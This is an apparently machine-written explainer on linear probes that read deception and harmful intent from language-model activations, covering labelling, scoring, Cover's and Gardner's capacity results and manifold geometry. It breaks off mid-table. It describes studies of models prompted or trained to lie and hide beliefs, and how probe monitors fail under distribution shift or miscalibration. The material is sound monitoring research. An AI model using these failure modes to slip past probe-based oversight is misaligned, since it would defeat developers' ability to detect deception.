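# When linear probes can read deception and harmful intent from a model's activations, and when they must fail

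## What does a linear probe read from a model's activations?

A linear probe is a simple classifier used to detect a concept from a neural network's internal state, or activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2016 for image-recognition networks, and researchers now also apply it to large language models. AI safety researchers usually probe for deception by the model and harmful intent in a user's request. A developer who could detect either from the activations would not have to rely on what the model writes. Probes also need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

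Published results range from near-perfect detection to rankings worse than chance. Some of that spread comes from geometry, which limits what a flat boundary can separate, and some comes from choices about labels and scores. Those choices must be clear before the geometry is of much use.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the vector that a layer produces for a token is called an activation. An activation typically contains thousands of numbers, and individual numbers may not have a meaning that a person could name.

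Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the vector it receives. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the step for token t at layer l as

h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

Attn is the attention mechanism's output, which brings in information from the tokens up to and including t. MLP is the output of a small network that works on one token at a time. The running total h is called the residual stream, and most probes read it. Course notes from the Bau Lab credit the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

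Attention allows the activation at a late token to carry information about everything before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) give an example in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then copied individual activations into that run from a second run, in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The answer shifted when they copied activations over the city's name, and also when they copied those over the statement's last word and full stop, where the model seems to store information about whether the whole statement is true. They placed their probes at that last word and full stop.

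### Fitting the probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects examples with and without the concept, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. The probe multiplies each number in an activation x by the corresponding weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b, which gives the score w·x + b. A score above a threshold counts as a detection. The activations that score at the threshold form a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a line, and w is perpendicular to it.

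There are two common ways to find w. The simpler one subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones. The other, logistic regression, converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree even on clean data. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and equals t·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that varies between −3 and 3 in both classes and averages zero. The class means differ by (2, 0), so the difference of means scores a statement by its first number, t + f, in which f can outweigh t. Logistic regression moves towards the direction (1, −1), because the first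 number minus the second is exactly t. It classifies better, but truth is stored along (1, 0), not along the direction it finds. Marks and Tegmark make this argument in general form, and in their experiments, intervening along the difference of means had the stronger effect on the model's answers. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found on Llama-3.1-8B that logistic regression detected better and the difference of means steered better for deception and high-stakes situations, but that the reverse was true for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief.

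A response has many tokens and a monitor needs one score. The plainest rule averages the token scores:

score = (1/n) · Σ w·x_j, plus b

Other rules use only the last token, take the maximum over tokens, or learn how much weight to give each token. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so Kramár and colleagues also tried probes that take the highest score over sliding windows of ten tokens.

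The pooling rule affects the fitted direction w as well as the score, so w depends on how the probe is fitted as well as on the model. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted one direction on the maximum over all tokens of a prompt and another on the last token, at the same layer of the same models. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones well when applied to activations pooled the other way.

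### How harm and deception become labels

The easiest way to label prompts for harmful intent is by the dataset they came from. Llorente-Saguer took harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and benign ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Datasets labeled this way also differ in ways unrelated to harm. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts mostly do not, so a classifier that looked only at the final punctuation would have separated the two almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the punctuation before fitting anything.

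More careful labelling requires human reviewers. For the probes on Gemini, cybersecurity experts labelled attack prompts and "hard negatives", which are harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) reviewed pairs of requests on the same topic by hand. A request counted as harmful if fulfilling it would materially enable harm; dangerous vocabulary alone was not enough. Schwarz states that the label describes the request as worded. An incident responder and an attacker may ask for the same analysis of the same malware, and the label would not distinguish them. "Harmful intent" in this literature is therefore mostly a property of the text that the model reads.

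Deception is harder to label because it depends on both what a model writes and what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the model's statement from its belief, and its belief from the facts. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is inaccurate if it believes that, but lying if it believes the capital is Canberra and means the listener to accept Sydney. To establish the belief, Ren and colleagues ask about the same proposition three times without any pressure to lie, and add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and no lie. A second language model assigns the labels, and on 150 examples its final labels agreed with manual ones 86.4% of the time. If the manual labels are right, even a flawless detector scored against the model's labels would appear to err on about one example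 in seven.

Experiments also differ in who wrote the text. Marks and Tegmark wrote true and false statements for the model to read, so their probes concern truth rather than lying. Bajwa and Poesio reused a design from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They took 306 true facts, cut the last five words from each, and presented the remainder as the assistant's reply, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The probe reads activations only over the truncated fact, which is identical in both versions, so any difference must come from the instruction. The hope is that this difference reflects an intention to finish the sentence falsely, although the model wrote none of the text.

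In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute let models write their own answers to trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and do not require any further intent.

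Researchers disagree about whether such examples are the kind of deception that worries people in AI safety. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the term "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They doubt that much existing data qualifies. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned an automatic response to the name. A model told to play a liar may only be role-playing, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that it believes the false statement it makes.

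Cooney and colleagues tried to meet this objection for models trained to hide something. One model learned to treat the user as female and to deny knowing this. They kept only training examples in which the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning, then tested for the belief indirectly, such as by asking for a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. In the better of two base models, the trained gender shaped 78% of responses to such new tasks. This is decent evidence of a belief, though the method favours beliefs that the model spells out.

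### Two ways to score a probe

The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine possible pairs. The deceptive response scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

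AUROC involves no threshold, but a monitor needs one. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives the probe catches when the threshold allows false alarms on, for example, 1% of the negatives. This detection rate can be low even when the AUROC is high. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 honest and 100 deceptive responses, and 20 of the honest ones score above every deceptive one while the other 980 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.98. At a 1% false-positive rate, only ten honest responses may exceed the threshold, so the threshold has to fall among the scores of those top 20, and the probe catches none of the deceptive responses, whereas at 2% it catches all 100.

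This also happens with real probes, though less severely. Across twelve small models, Llorente-Saguer's best method had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A deployed nine-billion-parameter safety classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 and detected 30%.

The 1% false positive rate also depends on which negatives the researcher counts. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies to Alpaca instructions exceed it, but honest replies in a tenser setting could exceed it far more often. The calibration is also easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues replicated Apollo Research's deception probe, they found a discrepancy in the released threshold code, and correcting it lowered the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

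### Separable, decodable, and working on new data

Writers on probes often conflate three claims. Two sets of activations are linearly separable when some hyperplane has every activation from one set on one side and every activation from the other set on the opposite side. This describes only the examples at hand. A concept is linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it on new examples better than the best constant guess, such as always answering "honest" where most responses are honest. The probe may still make many mistakes. A monitor also needs the probe to keep working under distribution shift, when the new data differ in kind from the data the probe was fitted to.

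Llorente-Saguer, for instance, calls harmful intent linearly separable based on that AUROC of 0.982. A probe that completely separated the evaluation prompts would have an AUROC of exactly 1, so 0.982 supports only the weaker claim that harmful intent is decodable.

Accuracy can drop much further on new kinds of examples than on new examples of a familiar kind. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on activations to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, and accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections. One classifier, on the model Gemma-3-27b, scored 99.4% on those prompts but recognised none of the harmful prompts in a different collection. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can't show whether the classifier had stopped ranking harmful prompts above benign ones or its scores had merely shifted. Schwarz found that ranking gets worse too. AUROC, which measures ranking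 without a fixed threshold, fell from 0.996–0.999 on a broad test to 0.701–0.860 on harmful and harmless requests about the same topics.

A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) studied cases in which a model denies having hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on other data had an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases, while a new probe trained on half of them reached 0.95 on the other half.

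### The convex-hull criterion

Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In the plane, it is the shape that a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose.

In a two-dimensional example, three honest responses have activations (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and three deceptive ones have activations (2, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3). The convex hulls of the two groups are triangles that do not touch. Their closest points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the perpendicular bisector of the segment between those points is the line x₁ + x₂ = 3. With w = (1, 1) and b = −3, the honest responses score −3, −1 and −1, and the deceptive ones score 1, 2 and 2. The margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest example, is about 0.71.

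The same construction works in any number of dimensions. *Machine Learning Homework Solution*, by Li and Pavlu, begins its proof with the closest pair of points, A and B. If some point of A's hull lay on or beyond the halfway hyperplane, the straight path from A to that point would stay inside the hull and at first get closer to B, so A would not be the closest point in its hull to B.

Suppose a fourth deceptive response lies at (0.5, 0.5), inside the honest triangle. This point equals half of (0, 0) plus a quarter each of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Because a probe's score is linear, the point's score is the same mixture of the three honest scores. Any line that puts all three honest responses on the negative side therefore puts the new one there too, so no choice of w and b separates the two classes. The same reasoning applies whenever two hulls share a point. The old line still classifies six of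 the seven responses correctly, so a probe can remain useful even when a single odd or mislabelled example makes the classes inseparable.

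## When can a linear probe separate any labels at all, even meaningless ones?

A linear probe can separate two sets of activations even when their labels are meaningless. A researcher could label prompts "deceptive" or "honest" by tossing a coin, and if there were few enough prompts relative to the number of dimensions, some linear probe would reproduce every label. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover calculated how many points can be separated this way in a given number of dimensions.

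### Counting the labellings that a hyperplane can produce

There are 2^P ways to label P points in N dimensions + or −. Cover counted the labellings for which some hyperplane through the origin has all the + points on one side and all the − points on the other. This number, C(P, N), is the same for any P points in general position. For hyperplanes through the origin, general position means that any N of the points (or all of them, if there are fewer than N) are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In the plane, for example, no two points can lie on the same line through the origin. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution are in general position with probability 1.

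*Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point at a time. Suppose we know C(P, N) and add a new point x. Any hyperplane that separates the old points has x on one side or the other, so each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of all P + 1 points. Both labels for x are possible exactly when some hyperplane that produces the old labelling can pass through x, because tilting that hyperplane slightly then puts x on either side.

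It remains to count the labellings of the old points that a hyperplane through both the origin and x can produce. Such a hyperplane contains the whole line through x, so only the old points' positions perpendicular to that line matter. Flattening the space along the line leaves P points in N − 1 dimensions, and the number of labellings is C(P, N − 1). Therefore

C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

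A single point can take either label, so C(1, N) = 2. In one dimension, the only choice is whether w is positive or negative, so C(P, 1) = 2 however many points there are. The recursion works like Pascal's triangle, and from these starting values it gives

C(P, N) = 2 · Σ (P − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1

For three points in the plane, this is 2 · (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. When P is no larger than N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^(P−1), so all 2^P labellings are separable. This can also be shown directly. If the labels are +1 and −1, finding a w that gives each point exactly its label as a score means solving P linear equations in N unknowns, which is possible whenever the points are linearly independent.

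If the points are not in general position, the number of linearly separable labelings can only fall. In the simplest case, two examples have identical activations but opposite labels, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

### The bias term and the corners of a square

Cover's hyperplanes pass through the origin, but a probe also has a bias b. The bias is equivalent to one more dimension, because w·x + b is the dot product of the longer vectors (w, b) and (x, 1). A probe with a bias on N-dimensional activations can therefore produce C(P, N + 1) labellings. General position now means that no N + 1 points lie on a common hyperplane. In the plane, this means that no three points lie on a line.

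The four corners of a square satisfy this condition. With P = 4 points in N = 2 dimensions, the number of separable labellings is 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, out of 16. Two of the 14 give every corner the same label. In another eight, one corner differs from the other three, and a line can cut that corner off. In the remaining four, two neighbouring corners share one label and the opposite two share the other, so a line down the middle separates them. The two labellings that are not separable give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels. They are XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two features is true, and its complement. No line can separate the two classes because the diagonals cross at the centre of the square, so the classes' convex hulls share a point.

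Adding a dimension removes the exception. Mehlig gives the corners a third coordinate, 0 for one class and 1 for the other, so that a horizontal plane separates them. This coordinate depends on the labels, but lifting any single corner out of the plane works without using them. The four points are then in general position in three dimensions, where a plane can separate all 2 · (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16 possible labelings.

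### Why the transition falls at two points per dimension

The chance that a random labelling is separable is C(P, N) divided by 2^P, which equals the chance that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than N heads. With P = 2N there are 2N − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than N times. By symmetry, the chance that the labelling is separable is then exactly one half.

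With many tosses, the number of heads stays close to its average, so the transition sharpens as N grows. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives a normal approximation for large N, equivalent to Φ((2N − P)/√P), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below z. In 10 dimensions, a random labelling of 16 points is separable 85% of the time and one of 24 points 20% of the time. In 1,000 dimensions, a random labelling of 1,800 points is inseparable about once in a million times, while one of 2,200 points is separable about once in 100,000. Two points per dimension is called the perceptron capacity, after an early artificial neuron that computes the same thing as a linear probe. Mehlig derives the same figure by showing that if randomly labelled points arrive one at a time, a hyperplane can separate 2N of them on average before the first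 failure.

Capacity describes how many points a linear probe can typically separate, without guaranteeing that it can separate them under every labelling. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, contrasts capacity with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set for which every labelling is separable. That limit is one point per dimension, half the capacity.

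A linear probe on activations with 8,192 dimensions can separate all 2^1000 labellings of 1,000 examples in general position. With a bias term, it can separate any labelling of up to 8,193 such examples, and it has an even chance of separating a random labelling of 16,386. Many probing datasets are far smaller. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's paired honest and deceptive prompts give 612 activations, counting one averaged activation per response. Perfectly separating so few examples in a space this wide is no evidence that the model represents deception.

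Real activations may span fewer dimensions than each vector has entries. If the 1,000 activations all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, a random labelling of 202 of them would have an even chance of being separable, and a random labelling of all 1,000 would almost never be separable. More often, activations lie close to such a subspace but not exactly in it. Small deviations in the remaining directions are then enough for separation in Cover's sense, although the gap between the classes may be tiny.

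### Requiring a margin

In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how the capacity falls when every example must lie at least a distance κ from the hyperplane. Chung gives the result as an integral. Written out, it is

1/α(κ) = (1 + κ²) · Φ(κ) + κ · φ(κ)

Here α(κ) is the capacity, the largest number of randomly labelled points per dimension that a hyperplane can typically separate with margin κ. Φ(κ) is again the chance that a standard normal number falls below κ, and φ(κ) = e^(−κ²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve at κ. The formula assumes that the numbers in each activation are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, that the labels are fair coin tosses, and that N and P are very large.

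| Margin κ | Capacity per dimension | Examples in 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | about 16,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | about 7,900 |
| 1 | 0.52 | about 4,300 |
| 2 | 0.20 | about 1,600 |

At κ = 0 the formula gives 1/α = Φ(0) = 1/2, which is Cover's result. A margin of 1 cuts the capacity to about a quarter of its value at κ = 0, even though that margin is small compared with the typical length of an activation under these assumptions, which is √8,192, or about 91.

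The right-hand side is an average of squared shortfalls. If we choose a direction without looking at the labels, and count an example's score as positive when it is on the correct side, the scores are standard normal. An example with score z falls short of the margin by κ − z whenever z is below κ. The average squared shortfall, counting zero for examples that have none, is exactly 1/α(κ). Separation is typically possible as long as the squared shortfalls of all P examples add up to less than N, the number of dimensions in the activation.

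The formula also gives a baseline for margins. A probe could separate 1,000 randomly labelled 8,192-dimensional activations with a margin of up to about 2.7. So if a researcher finds a margin of 2 for deception on 1,000 standardised activations of this size, random labels could have given a margin at least as large. The 2.7 figure is only a rough guide, because the numbers in a real activation are correlated. Activations with the same label also tend to resemble one another, and Chung notes that Gardner's theory does not cover this case. The next section covers the separate calculation needed for the capacity of whole classes of activations.

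### When the labels depend on the data

Coin-toss labels are the worst case. Labels for a concept the model represents should be easier to separate, and *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculates how much easier. It assumes that activations follow a normal distribution and that the probability of a positive label is the logistic function of β₀ + γ₀X, where X is the activation's position along one true direction, scaled to have variance 1. γ₀ sets how strongly the labels depend on X, and β₀ sets how unequal in size the two classes are.

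There is again a sharp transition. In large samples, the data are almost certainly separable if N/P is above a threshold h, and almost certainly not if it is below. The threshold is

h(β₀, γ₀) = the minimum over t₀ and t₁ of the average of (t₀Y + t₁YX − Z)₊²

Y is the label, +1 or −1. Z is an independent standard normal variable that stands for the score from directions unrelated to the label, while t₀ and t₁ describe how much weight the probe gives to the bias and to the true direction. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, so the expression is another average of squared shortfalls. Minimizing over t₀ and t₁ finds the combination that leaves the least shortfall for the unrelated directions to make up.

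With no signal and equal classes, the best choice is t₀ = t₁ = 0, which gives h = 1/2, Cover's threshold of two points per dimension. As the signal grows, h falls towards 0, so a hyperplane can separate more examples per dimension.

Unequal classes also lower h, even when the labels have nothing to do with the activations. If 90% of the labels are positive, the threshold is 0.255, or nearly four examples per dimension. In Candès and Sur's simulations, which used 4,000 examples at a time, the data were never separable when N/P was below 0.24 and always separable when it was above 0.28. The same holds with the classes swapped, so a dataset with one deceptive response for every nine honest ones can be separated by accident with about half as many dimensions as a balanced dataset of the same size.

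Candès and Sur studied separability because unregularised logistic regression has no solution when a hyperplane separates the data. The six honest and deceptive points from the convex hull example show why. With the w and b given there, the total logistic loss, the quantity to be minimised, is about 1.24. Multiplying w and b by 10 leaves the boundary where it was but moves every score ten times further from zero, and the loss falls to about 0.00014. A larger multiple always lowers the loss further, so the weights that a computer reports depend on when it stopped fitting.

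The probabilities are then arbitrary too. The deceptive point nearest to the boundary has a probability of 0.73 with the original weights and 0.99995 when they are multiplied by ten, although the data and the boundary are the same. Penalizing large weights makes the best-fitting weights finite again.

### How often real training sets are separable

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, measured separability in a 28-layer language model on six datasets of human-written text, with labels such as sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and whether a statement about a city is true. For each of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer, they looked for a hyperplane that made no errors on the training examples. They found such a hyperplane for 152 combinations (90.5%). The simpler perceptron algorithm, limited to 2,000 passes through the data, succeeded for 144.

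Gao and colleagues treat these counts as diagnostic only, because some of the fits did not converge. A fit that stops too early can miss a separating hyperplane, but any hyperplane with zero training errors proves that the set is separable. Any error in the count of 152 therefore probably makes it too low.

Separability on the training set had little to do with accuracy on new examples. The statements about cities and the hate-speech examples were each separable in 26 of 28 layers. Gao and colleagues then fitted penalised logistic probes to six models and tested the best layer of each. Accuracy on new examples was about 99% or more for the cities but only 74–79% for hate speech. It was 72–75% for a collection of common claims, which was separable in 24 layers.

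The size of the penalty mattered more. Choosing it on a separate validation set, instead of fixing it in advance, raised best-layer accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. For hate speech on Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.9%. The data, the layers and the kind of classifier were the same, so the gain came entirely from choosing a better hyperplane.

The ratio of examples to dimensions affects both separability and accuracy on new data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples in 12 settings and compared the measured accuracy with a prediction based on a simplified theory of logistic regression. The median rank correlation was 0.86. They reported the best correlation over a range of penalties in each setting, which somewhat overstates the theory's fit, but the trend was positive in all 12.

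### Random labels as a control

Researchers worried about what a good probe score means well before they probed chatbots for deception. In 2019 they usually probed much smaller language models for grammatical properties, such as parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed fitting a second probe to random labels and comparing the two probes' scores.

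A test with random labels can give each distinct word a random tag and keep it wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might be tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's tag, but this also helps on new sentences because words recur. Labelling every example with a fresh coin toss would be less useful, because Cover's theorem guarantees a perfect score on the training set if there are enough dimensions, and the expected score on new examples is at chance whatever the probe has memorised.

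Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which supported the preference for simple probes. Probes on two layers of the language model ELMo differed only slightly in accuracy but widely in selectivity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected to the control task. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for the control therefore just memorises each word's tag, which is not much like modelling language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. If so, control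 accuracy should not depend on the activations, but it dropped substantially when they came from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the activations identify individual words very well, and is weaker evidence about the probe than the original argument implied.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a standard check. Recent versions of the check randomise labels in a way that tests for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict success or failure from activations at various positions in the model's reasoning. A probe could score well just by identifying the position and predicting its usual success rate. The control shuffles the real labels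 among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with average AUROC gains of 0.284 and 0.263 on the two models. This is better evidence than a high AUROC alone, but it rules out only the position shortcut.

A probe computed as a difference of means on one dataset and applied unchanged to another cannot have memorised the labels it is scored on. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two controls for such probes, random labels and random directions, and compares the real result with the spread of each control's scores. The spread matters because the two controls differ more in spread than in average score.

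### What makes a probe succeed on new examples

One simple linear probe averages the activations from m labelled examples of each of two classes, then assigns a new activation to the class with the nearer average. Its direction is the difference between the two averages, and its threshold lies halfway between them. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) develops a theory of how often this probe errs. The paper studies visual concepts in the monkey brain and in image-recognition networks, but the geometry is the same for any activations.

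The theory predicts the error from a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. For new examples of class a, the error rate is approximately 1 − Φ(SNR), the chance that a standard normal number exceeds the ratio. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, give a version for m examples per class, which in simpler symbols is

SNR = ½ · (S + B/m) / √((1/D + O_b + O_ab)/m + O_a)

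Every term is measured relative to the spread of class a, R_a², which is the average squared distance of its activations from their centre.

The signal S is the squared distance between the two class centres divided by R_a². A larger distance or a tighter class makes errors rarer.

The bias B is R_b²/R_a² − 1 and is unrelated to the probe's own b. The average of a few scattered examples tends to lie far from the true centre, so it is a poor match even for members of its own class. If class a is more scattered than class b, B is negative and members of class a are misclassified more often. Dividing B by m makes this effect shrink as m grows and the averages improve.

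D is the dimensionality of class a, the effective number of directions in which it varies. It equals (Σv_i)²/Σv_i², where v_i is the variance along the class's i-th principal axis. A class that varies equally in 50 directions has D = 50, and one that varies almost entirely in a single direction has D near 1. High dimensionality helps because two random deviations from the class mean are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions, so the deviations of the labelled examples barely affect a new example's score.

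Of the overlap terms, O_a and O_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the two centres, and O_ab measures how far the two classes vary in the same directions. Only O_a is not divided by m, because it comes from the new example's own deviation along the line that the probe reads, which more labelled examples cannot reduce.

Suppose S = 0.5, so that the squared distance between the centres is half the spread, and D = 50, with no bias or overlap. With one labelled example per class, SNR is 0.25/√0.02, or about 1.77, and the error rate is about 4%. With D = 10, the error rate would be 21%. With D = 50 and five examples per class, it is below one in 10,000. But if D = 50 and O_a = 0.02, the error rate is about 11% with one example per class and falls only to about 4% with unlimited examples.

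The formula applies only to the difference of means. Logistic regression can sometimes get below such a floor because its direction doesn't have to follow the line between the centres, as in the earlier example of a truth feature mixed with an unrelated one.

The theory also explains how a probe can separate meaningless labels perfectly and still be useless. If a coin toss decides each label, both classes are samples from the same distribution. Their true centres and spreads are equal, so S and B are both zero. The SNR is therefore zero, and the predicted error on new examples is 50%, however wide the margin on the training set.

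Having many dimensions is therefore not enough for a probe to classify accurately from a few examples. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, a 2024 review, compares this kind of learning in trained and untrained image networks. A linear readout of the trained network's activations was very accurate on pairs of objects that the network had not learned to classify, while the same method did poorly on a randomly initialised network. Random networks can have as many dimensions as trained ones, and Cover's theorem applies equally to both, but training changes where the classes lie.

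Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, tested a one-example version of the theory on four image networks. They trained each network to recognise 35 of 40 visual rules, such as "all three shapes are the same", and tested it on the other five. The network saw one example of a new rule and had to choose which of two further examples followed it. The errors closely matched the theory's predictions in all four networks. A stronger signal consistently went with fewer errors, but dimensionality predicted errors less reliably. The most accurate network gained its advantage mainly by moving the classes further apart relative to their spread, while losing dimensions and increasing the overlap.

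## How does the shape of a class of activations decide whether it can be separated?

Cover's and Gardner's capacities count isolated points, but a probe for deception has to separate groups of points. Deceptive answers vary in length, tone and topic, and each produces a different activation. The probe has to put all of these activations on the same side of the hyperplane.

One way to study separability is to treat all the activations that share a label as a single geometric object, called a class manifold. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) calculated how many such objects a hyperplane can separate. Their motivating example was vision, where the same dog produces a different pattern of brain activity from every angle. Mathematicians reserve "manifold" for smooth shapes, but Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population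 geometry* that neuroscientists also use it for irregular clouds of points, which is the form a sample of activations usually takes.

If a hyperplane has a whole class of activations on one side, it has the class's convex hull on that side too. Whether a hyperplane can separate two classes therefore depends on the shape and position of their hulls, even when a class manifold contains infinitely many activations.

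### Upper and lower limits on the number of classes

Suppose P classes of activations lie in N dimensions, and each class varies in D directions of its own. Each class gets the label + or − by coin toss, and all its activations share that label. Manifold capacity is the largest P/N at which a hyperplane through the origin can typically separate the + classes from the − classes.

If the classes shrink to points, Cover's result applies and the capacity is 2. This is the upper limit.

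For the lower limit, let each class grow until it fills its D directions completely. The weight vector w must then be perpendicular to all of them, since otherwise the score would run from minus infinity to plus infinity within one class. If the classes vary in unrelated directions, they use up PD dimensions between them. In the N − PD dimensions that remain, each class looks like a single point, and Cover's result allows two points per dimension. So P can be at most 2(N − PD), which gives

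P/N = 2/(1 + 2D)

With D = 20 and activations of 4,096 dimensions, the lower limit is about 200 classes. Their variation takes up almost 4,000 dimensions, and the remaining 100 or so have room for about 200 points. The upper limit is 8,192 classes. Classes of finite size fall between these limits, which differ by a factor of 41, so the number of directions alone does little to determine how many classes can be separated.

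### The mean-field formula

Chung and colleagues found the capacity for classes of any size and shape with a mean-field calculation, a method from physics that replaces the detailed influence of all the other classes with random numbers of the right size. The result is

1/α(κ) = the average over T of the minimum over V of ‖V − T‖², where V · S ≥ κ for every point S in the class

Here α(κ) is the capacity with margin κ. Each class has D + 1 directions of its own, the D in which it varies and one from the origin to the class. T holds D + 1 independent standard normal numbers. They represent the scores that a probe fitted only to the other classes would give these directions, with the sign flipped if the class is labelled −. V holds the scores after the probe is adjusted to put every member of this class on the correct side with margin κ. The formula measures the smallest adjustment that achieves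 this.

This limit has the same form as the one in Gardner's calculation, where the squared shortfalls of all the examples had to add up to less than N. Here the sum has one term per class, however many activations the class contains, and it must also be less than N. For a class that consists of a single point, the term is exactly the squared shortfall.

The smallest adjustment always points towards or away from one point in the class's convex hull, depending on the label. Chung and colleagues call this the anchor point. If we replaced every class with its anchor point, the hyperplane with the largest margin would stay the same. A class's anchor point moves when the other classes move.

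A class that lies well clear of the margin does not constrain the hyperplane. A somewhat larger class, or one closer to the hyperplane, touches the margin at a single point, called its anchor. If the class's convex hull has flat faces, as the hull of any finite sample of activations does, a whole edge or face can rest against the margin. A very large class can force the hyperplane to run parallel to every direction in which the class varies, and its anchor point then lies inside the hull. This last case gives rise to the lower limit.

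### Effective radius and dimension

The exact formula depends on the full shape of the class, but two numbers usually account for most of the shape's effect. The effective radius R is the root-mean-square distance from the class's centre to its anchor point, measured in units of the centre's distance from the origin. The effective dimension D_M is the average of (t · ŝ)², where t is the part of T along the directions of variation and ŝ is the unit vector from the centre to the anchor point. For a round ball, ŝ always points opposite to t, so D_M equals D. In an elongated class, the anchor point stays near the long axes, so D_M is smaller than D.

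Once D_M is about 5 or more, the capacity is approximately

α(κ) ≈ α₀((κ + R√D_M)/√(1 + R²))

where α₀ is Gardner's capacity for points. A class therefore behaves like its centre alone, with an extra margin of R√D_M around it. For round classes with D = 20 and no further margin required, the formula gives the following numbers, with the exact limits in the first and last rows.

| Radius R | Effective margin | Separable classes in 4,096 dimensions |
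|---|---|---|
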